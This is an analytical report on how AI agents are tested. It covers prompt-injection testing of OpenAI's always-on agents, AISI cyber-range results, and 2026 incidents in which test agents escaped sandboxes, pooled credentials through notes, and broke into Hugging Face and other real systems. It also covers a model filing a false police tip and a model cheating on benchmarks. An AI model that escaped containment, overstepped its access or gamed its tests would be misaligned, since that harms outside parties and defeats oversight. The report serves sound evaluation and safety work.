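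Some increase is inevitable, because a longer run has more chances to go wrong. If each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. If the risk instead came from information leaking between pairs of tasks, the rate would become about 25%, since seven tasks form 21 pairs and twelve form 66. The observed figure lies between the two. OpenAI's text gives no sample sizes for this test, so we can't tell which assumption is closer, but the difference would matter a lot for a dot that has done hundreds of tasks. Letting the model reason more helped in the longer runs and made little difference in the shorter ones.

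This is the most informative result in the appendix. It measures something an always-on agent does that a single-task test cannot show, and it got worse with length.

OpenAI also sent dots misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. It found no failures in a further test where an online message board contained improper instructions from other agents.

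### What zero successes in 2,638 attempts can show

A dot that reads its owner's email all day gives attackers many more chances at prompt injection than an assistant that opens one message on request. OpenAI tested this risk with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious emails. GPT-Red had details of the dot's confirmation policy, task and tools, and tried to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments.

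In the bulk version, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks, for a total of 16,600 attack emails. In the iterative version, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on how the dot responded, and each new draft went to a fresh dot with no memory of the earlier ones. The 100 chains of rewrites included 2,638 valid attempts. No attack succeeded in either version.

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

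$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Test | What counts as independent | $n$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Each attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Iterative | Each chain | 100 | 3% |
| Bulk | Each attack email | 16,600 | 0.02% |
| Bulk | Each run | 100 | 3% |

The attempts within a chain are surely not independent. They are about 26 drafts of one email, and if the basic idea is hopeless, all of them are likely to fail. If only the chains are independent, the 3% limit applies to the chance that at least one draft in a chain gets through. In the extreme case where all the drafts in a chain succeed or fail together, it also applies to each email. The right limit for a single email is probably between 0.11% and 3%, and the safer reading is that at most about 3% of persistent attackers of this kind would succeed.

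The qualifier "of this kind" matters because OpenAI trained Astra to resist prompt injection by attacking it with the GPT-Red approach, and the dots tests used an internal version of the same attacker. For its jailbreak tests, which try to talk the model into giving harmful help, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. It mentions no such separation for dots. A larger sample would not measure resistance to attacks that GPT-Red would not generate.

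On OpenAI's general test of injected instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. At that rate, we would expect five or six of the 2,638 attacks in the dots test to succeed, but none did. The chance of that would be well under 1%, so either the dots setup is safer, perhaps because of its confirmation policy, or its attacks were easier.

Human testers were more successful. Their early attempts exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. All attempts to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. OpenAI does not give a success rate for the human testers. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, but justifies the launch by saying that attacks typically needed a lot of setup, plus either very permissive prompts or advanced techniques across several channels. A very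 permissive prompt is not unusual for a product whose appeal is that it works without supervision, although OpenAI did retest cases in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

### The ratings that dots inherited

The appendix's section on dangerous capabilities is only a few sentences long. Because dots run on Astra, they have the same ratings as Astra, which are High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. The section has no entry for AI self-improvement, the third area in which OpenAI rates its models. It refers readers to the tests of Astra for details.

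There is a reasonable case for this. When OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in August, it explained that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". If that bound is accurate, a new product built on the model can only use capabilities the tests have already found. The cyber rating is also already Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale, so extra access could not raise it. The practical purpose of a rating is to trigger safeguards, and dots share theirs with other Astra products. OpenAI checked that these safeguards still worked. Its monitors blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming requests in both the dots and Codex harnesses. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity with dots and 85% with Codex.

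The case against starts with the wording of the Critical rating, which is conditional. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". That wording does not show whether a dot provides those tools and that access, or how much closer it comes to doing so than Codex did.

A test at maximum reasoning effort gives an upper bound only for the harness in which it ran. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted an example from Astra's launch. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, the model scored 62.7% in the default harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in OpenAI's custom harness, at a cost of $19,000. The custom harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. An agent that runs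 for days needs something similar. The 37-point gain makes it hard to assume that the harness adds nothing in hacking or biology, though it does not imply an equal gain there.

Dots could still reach a higher rating in biology, but not in cybersecurity. Astra came closest to the Critical threshold on a prediction test about virus shells, where it scored 0.528 and needed 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same, so the choice of model seems to make little difference on this test. It is still unknown whether days of work on a cloud computer would help, but OpenAI could find out by running the test in the dots harness.

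Inheriting the cyber rating seems fine, and inheriting the biology rating is a plausible guess that OpenAI could have checked. Neither rating measures the change in reach. In terms of the two-by-two test for the booking agent, OpenAI compared old and new access for the model's behaviour and safeguards, but not for its dangerous capabilities. It did not publish a success rate for any harmful task that a dot can complete and Astra in Codex cannot.

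### New models, new users and new logins

In the version OpenAI tested in September, every dot ran on the same model. That arrangement lasted about five weeks. On 3 November, OpenAI was adding a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Sood in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (2026). Dots would choose between Terra and Astra for each task and could use several models on one job. The aim was partly to save computing power, according to Forlini in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

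A cheaper model may be less skilled, which would reduce a dot's reach, but it may also be worse at staying within its limits. GPT-6 Sol, for example, beat only one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets, but on the message-board test it took unauthorised actions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra took none. Results for dots on Astra may therefore not hold for dots on Terra.

Access to dots also widened. Some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan were already testing them by 20 November, as Dent reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to all Plus subscribers and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where individual subscribers had no access at launch. For large organisations, the default setting changed from off to on.

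With the same rollout, dots can sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). American subscribers can also now approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). The password manager is probably the larger change, because it could give a dot access to many accounts at once, including ones without a connector.

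It is unclear whether OpenAI repeated the dots tests for any of this. It did document the new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 26 October, eight days before the news that dots would use Terra, and covers several of the same alignment tests, including the one on warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November with its own change log. In late November, the list of updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page had no separate entry for dots, but it also lacked the GPT-6.2 card, so the missing dots entry proves little. Forlini's article on the December rollout covers prices, efficiency and models but mentions no new safety tests.

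Forlini also doesn't say whether dots now run on GPT-6.2. If they do, the inherited ratings have changed. GPT-6.2 Astra has a High rating for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The September appendix omits that area. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has a Critical cyber rating, whereas GPT-6 Sol was below Critical. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks. A lower price can also widen reach, because the same money buys more attempts.

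Keverenge reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses next. When OpenAI introduced texting, it allowed only the owner to text a dot. Email addresses normally accept messages from anyone. Unless OpenAI adds a similar restriction, attackers will be able to email a dot directly.

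## UK network tests: how budgets and starting access change results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured the success rate and price of a complete attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra includes neither figure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into its hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. How far these results apply to real networks depends on the test conditions.

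### The Zero Energy result

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agent starts on a connected machine but has no company login, and it has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find. The figures below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

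| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving it out seems fair. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is about 76%, and counting the stopped run as a failure would reduce it to about 66%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the bound is about 78%. These bounds apply to repeated attacks on Zero Energy, the only company network in the test, and not to company networks in general.

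The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to a single attempt. But an attacker can partly substitute money for time by running several attempts at once and stopping when one succeeds. If twelve simultaneous attempts went like AISI's twelve, the first would succeed after about five hours, and the attacker would have spent roughly $600 to $700 in total.

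### What the conditions imply for real networks

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or after completely bypassing its safeguards. An ordinary customer would achieve much less. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to talk it into prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long attack involves many requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, but these facts don't establish how often an attack would succeed using the product as sold. AISI also tested a pre-release version of Astra, which may differ a little from the one OpenAI launched a week later.

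The range had automated protection software, but nobody watched for alerts or responded to them. The result is therefore probably too pessimistic for a well-defended company, because fifteen hours is long enough for a security team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. A company that leaves alerts unread over the weekend has less of this protection.

A setup error in the range's router also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first taking over the company's outward-facing computers, so the runs don't show whether either model could have got through that outer layer. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error alone doesn't explain the gap between versions, although the newer models may have made better use of it. Real networks contain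 mistakes too, but in a network without this one, a model would face an extra obstacle that AISI did not test. Errors in a test's network settings can also let an agent out of the test environment, and in 2026 some agents reached real systems during tests.

Other differences from real networks are harder to weigh. AISI made the attack easier by turning off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software also lacked security patches from September onwards. But the network was small and had no real users or neglected old systems, which usually give attackers more openings. It also had no cloud login services, although AISI notes that most organisations rely on them. I don't think any single adjustment can convert the result of 12 out of 12 into a success rate for a typical company.

 

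AISI also says a better harness, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. Since the success rate is already 100%, any improvement would mainly mean cheaper and faster attacks, or success on harder networks.

### A score is one point on a curve

An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), tested models on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens for the same model improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Someone who saw only the final scores could easily confuse gains from a larger budget with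 gains from a newer model.

$S_m(b)$ is the share of runs in which model $m$ succeeds within $b$ tokens. If each run stops at its first success, this share cannot fall as $b$ grows. A published score gives the share at one budget. If the share is still rising at the token cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with the same harness and more tokens. For example, Tom's Hardware quotes AISI as saying that the performance of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, was still improving at the 100-million-token cap and would probably continue to improve beyond it.

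A curve that flattens is better evidence of a limit, but the test's setup may be what flattens it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of long histories can have this effect. Their AISI study ran six models on five non-cyber benchmarks and added existing data from two sets of cyber tests. They used much larger budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with a typical 64,000. When a history grew too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary.

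Larger token budgets substantially improved results on Humanity's Last Exam, the mathematics set FrontierMath, the command-line benchmark TerminalBench and the cyber tests. Newer models generally gained more because they could use the extra tokens to solve harder tasks. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between two versions, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that this problem may grow as models advance.

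Results also depend on how a tester uses the budget. Splitting it among several short attempts worked best on question-answering benchmarks and worst on tasks where the agent changes a persistent environment, as it does in a network. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and let the model try again up to 999 times. This is fairly realistic for a break-in, because an attacker can tell whether it has worked, but much less so for an exam question, because a user who could check every answer would seldom need the model.

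A pass-or-fail goal also hides progress below the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. Its failure on the harder range therefore doesn't mean it couldn't attack networks at all.

### Comparing two versions

Two versions can differ in token price and speed as well as in skill. Let $p_m$ be the price per token of model $m$, and $r_m$ the number of tokens it processes per hour. A tester can compare versions at equal token counts, equal spending or equal running time.

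| Held equal | Comparison | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, $b$ | $S_1(b)$ and $S_2(b)$ | The models' efficiency, apart from price and speed |
| Cost, $c$ | $S_1(c/p_1)$ and $S_2(c/p_2)$ | What someone with a fixed sum can do |
| Time, $t$ | $S_1(r_1t)$ and $S_2(r_2t)$ | Whether defenders could respond in time |

These comparisons can give different results. If each of the new version's tokens costs three times as much, the money that buys 90 million tokens from the old version buys only 30 million from the new one. The new version could then do better than the old one at equal tokens but worse at equal cost.

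GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same final success rate on Zero Energy, so reporting only that rate would hide the difference between them. Judging by the medians, with a cap of either $200 or 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. The hours here are actual running time, whereas OpenAI's tests of dots used simulated deadlines. On this network, the newer version mostly did what the older one could already do, but for less money and in less time.

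In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on a benchmark of real software systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's cost comparison assumed the same token price for both models, so it is close to a comparison at equal tokens. This is useful for judging efficiency but may not match what a customer pays.

A tester also has to know which version of a model ran. AISI tested two snapshots (fixed, identifiable versions) of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier snapshot completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. But the later snapshot also completed a second range, an industrial control system, which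 no earlier model had completed.

The measured gap between two groups of models can depend on the test. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months behind. The longer task may require more sustained planning, or the leading closed models may make better use of a large budget. Running both groups at several budgets on each test would help separate these explanations.

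### Tools and elicitation

Tools affect scores outside cybersecurity too. Anthropic published results on Humanity's Last Exam for two of its 2026 models, each with and without tools such as web search.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |

This is a complete two-by-two comparison. Starting from Opus 4.6 without tools, the new model alone adds 16.8 points and the tools alone add 13.1, but together they add 24.7, less than the sum of 29.9. The gains overlap, whereas in the invented rebooking example they reinforced each other, plausibly because a model that already knows more answers gains less from looking them up. Agents with tools also tend to use more tokens, so part of the gain from tools may come from a larger budget.

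Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or harnesses. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked testers to examine failed runs and separate real failures from "spurious" ones. Spurious failures are those a developer could fix fairly easily, such as a misunderstanding about how to call a tool.

Elicitation can change results substantially. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. The original ranking was therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the weaker models. AISI similarly cautions that its tests may slightly understate open models' capabilities because it did not tune the setup for them.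 When a developer builds a harness around its new model and then runs the old one in it, unequal elicitation may explain some of the measured improvement.

Stronger models have also made cheating a problem for measurement. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the harness's prompts can affect how often the model cheats, so trying to elicit more ability may also elicit more cheating.

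Those runs shouldn't count as evidence that the model can write the software. But, as with the airline-policy loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found, a tester who deletes them loses information about what the model can reach.

### Missing test conditions in published results

Few published scores come with enough information for any of these comparisons. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines public test results with descriptions of the models and benchmarks. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, grouped into some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The researchers checked each combination for the minimum information needed to rerun the test.

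At least one item was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and both were missing every time.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Outside checks are rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

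Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. The system draws on leaderboards, contributed data and the output of testing software, so it could miss a token limit that a developer mentions only in a system card footnote. The 100% figure for agents is best read as a finding about these structured records, which still matter because people who compare versions often start from them.

Filling in the minimum fields would not fully solve the problem, because they include the harness and the limits on the run but have no separate entry for starting access. A record of the Zero Energy test could list the model, harness, token limit and success rate correctly and still omit the router error that let the models bypass the outer layer of the network.

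## Internet access during testing: the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

The router error in Zero Energy gave the models more access than AISI intended, but only to other parts of a simulated network. In several other tests in 2026, agents reached the real internet and broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests.

The internet access a tester declares can differ from the access the environment provides, and an agent may obtain more than either. OpenAI meant its agents to have no direct internet connection, and they had none until they exploited flaws in other software to get one. Anthropic told its models that they were offline when a setup mistake had left them connected. In a later group of cases, Anthropic deliberately gave its models web access, and they went beyond the intended limits.

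### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in isolated containers with ordinary computing tools but no direct internet connection. They installed software from a package store that OpenAI hosted internally.

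The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store, then used exposed login credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face. They had inferred that the site might hold answers to the test. The first warning signs had appeared two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training cannot open files that its task needs. It tries to reach the internet through the package store and fails. |
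| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in the store. |
| 26 May | Agents get online through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and some disallowed internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the store. An alert leads staff to the test, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brings the store down. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks the flaws it has found. |
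| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests, and agents are back on the internet a day later. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a breach. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

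The agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories, along with production credentials and some internal data. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used an account on one outside service and an application hosted on another. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

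As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. It had not traced the breach by watching its agents' traffic to Hugging Face. The July alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents had also gained administrator access.

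Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later failed on Zero Energy, also took part. Its agents generally got less far, but one read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential it found among the notes in the package store. An agent can therefore reach something because another agent found a way in and left a credential behind. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol alone may understate what it can reach alongside a stronger model.

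The test itself also pushed agents to look for more access. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents were more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some of their budgets were far larger than any customer gets. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the evidence that agents were after test answers, although their motive made little practical difference to Hugging Face.

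### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had found three break-ins by the next day. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, traces them to capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

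In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran the code within about an hour. The model then used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the application was real.

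Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

Both points looked weaker six weeks later. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic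 now attributes the incidents partly to reckless behaviour and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The July search had also missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other case as severe.

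The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about 0.004%. This is a poor estimate of how often a connected model will attack a real system, because the total covers many different tests and the July report doesn't give the number of runs with a working connection. AISI found a far higher rate when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That isn't a general rate either, because those runs all used one model on a hacking challenge with its cyber safeguards off.

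### Web access with limits

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It covers milder cases in which Claude, while using the live web, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or access token, or got around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

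Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description, and submitted the tip without a name. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

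Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. These limits were stated only in the prompt, and the connection itself let the model submit any form it could fill in. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and sending the tip took no hacking skill, so a cyber score would have given no warning.

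The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. On 9 October, it disclosed the tip and its decision to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these."

### Testing whether an agent is really offline

Anthropic's open connection should have been easy to find. Before a test starts, someone can try to contact outside servers from every machine the agent will use. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the break-ins. The check matters for the quality of the results as well as for safety, because a model wrongly told it is offline may behave differently from one told it is connected.

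OpenAI's environment would probably have passed the same check, because it had no direct internet connection. Finding the indirect route required an attacker that could discover new flaws in the package store. OpenAI's repairs in early July show that fixing known flaws guarantees little. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents got back online through a separate flaw the next day.

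Whether an environment has no internet access therefore depends partly on the model inside it. A barrier that held for the old version may not hold for a more capable one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat far more of the Sandbox Bench targets than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A developer would need to repeat the containment test with each substantially stronger model, using budgets as large as those in the real evaluation. OpenAI now plans regular automated attacks on its own research environment. The best attacker may be the new model itself, which creates a circular problem because the model has to be contained while it tests the containment.

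The package store also gave agents access that nobody had declared. OpenAI had provided it for installing software, but agents shared a login that also let them write to it, so they could leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. Describing their access as "can install packages" was accurate but omitted the write access that let hundreds of separate runs pool their discoveries.

During its cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages. It has since tested how newer models behave when they come across a message board. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, reports that a scan of recent internal tests found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an action if the model seems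 to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly got online.

### What models can reach before release

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model like this one may never get one, however much it can reach, though the law may still require its developer to report on it.

A model can also have more reach during testing than it does as a product, because developers remove safeguards and raise budgets to find the limits of its ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran its models on ExploitGym with the Codex harness and the instructions that customers' agents get. Their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked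 the three break-ins it studied closely. These results are reassuring about the products, but they also mean that a model may have its greatest reach before release, when outsiders know least about it.

In the January break-in, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target the month before the finished model was released. Anthropic did not find the transcript until about six months after the release. The model's system card could not have covered the incident because nobody at the company knew about it yet.

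Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model can affect a live environment while it trains there. Unintended access can also change the model. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could leave notes and get online through the package store. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards in training for solving tasks through unintended routes, and that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs. Unintended access in a training environment may therefore make the next version more likely to look for similar access.

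### What a test loses without the live web

Anthropic's internal tests should not produce another false police tip now that live web access is off. But the agents that customers use still work on the live web, so the tests now differ from deployment in what an agent can reach.

An offline copy of a website can include a working form, and a tester could watch whether the model submits something false. It is much harder to reproduce situations that nobody anticipated. The tip came from a randomly chosen page, and another October case involved link-shortening services, which the designer of an offline test might well have left out. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its models met roughly that situation by accident.

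Models may also behave differently when they recognise that an environment is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious code. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower rate alone doesn't show how much less harm they would do on the real internet. A 30% score in an offline test could come from a model that attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, which would do no harm on the real internet, or from one that calls every environment a simulation, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet, which could do a lot of harm there.

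Monitored live access is a possible compromise. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the earlier break-ins, and its tooling blocked all the cases in the October report. This is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of incident, because they were built after the ones they were tested on. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 break-in because that reasoning led it to classify the break-in as having no real stakes. Keeping access off for now seems sensible, provided that people who read the results know it was turned off.

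Anyone comparing versions of a model needs to know whether internet access changed between tests. If Anthropic tested an old model on the live web and tests its successor offline, it would have to rerun the old model offline before crediting the new one with any fall in harmful actions. The same applies to results from AISI, which no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### How long disclosure took

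| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Affected party told | Developer's public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| First three Claude break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, with one company still to reach | 30 July |
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 9 October |

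Most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. Anthropic published its July report a week after it started looking, but some of the break-ins were about three months old by then. No one at Anthropic knew about the police tip until 72 days after it happened, and the public report came 11 days later. A rule requiring prompt publication would have saved at most those 11 days, while closer monitoring could have saved far more. Developers can't rely on victims to notice either, since neither of the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had detected its break-in.

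The Australian government also learned late that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police also called the delay over the false tip "unacceptable", even though the damage there was minor too.

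The incident reports were the quickest form of disclosure, and their early explanations needed correcting. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections are not a failure if the company dates them and doesn't change its claims silently. OpenAI, for example, updated its account to say that Astra was not involved. Its technical report later added that another model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to the package store on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but readers need the second to understand how close the incident came to involving the model that OpenAI released in September.

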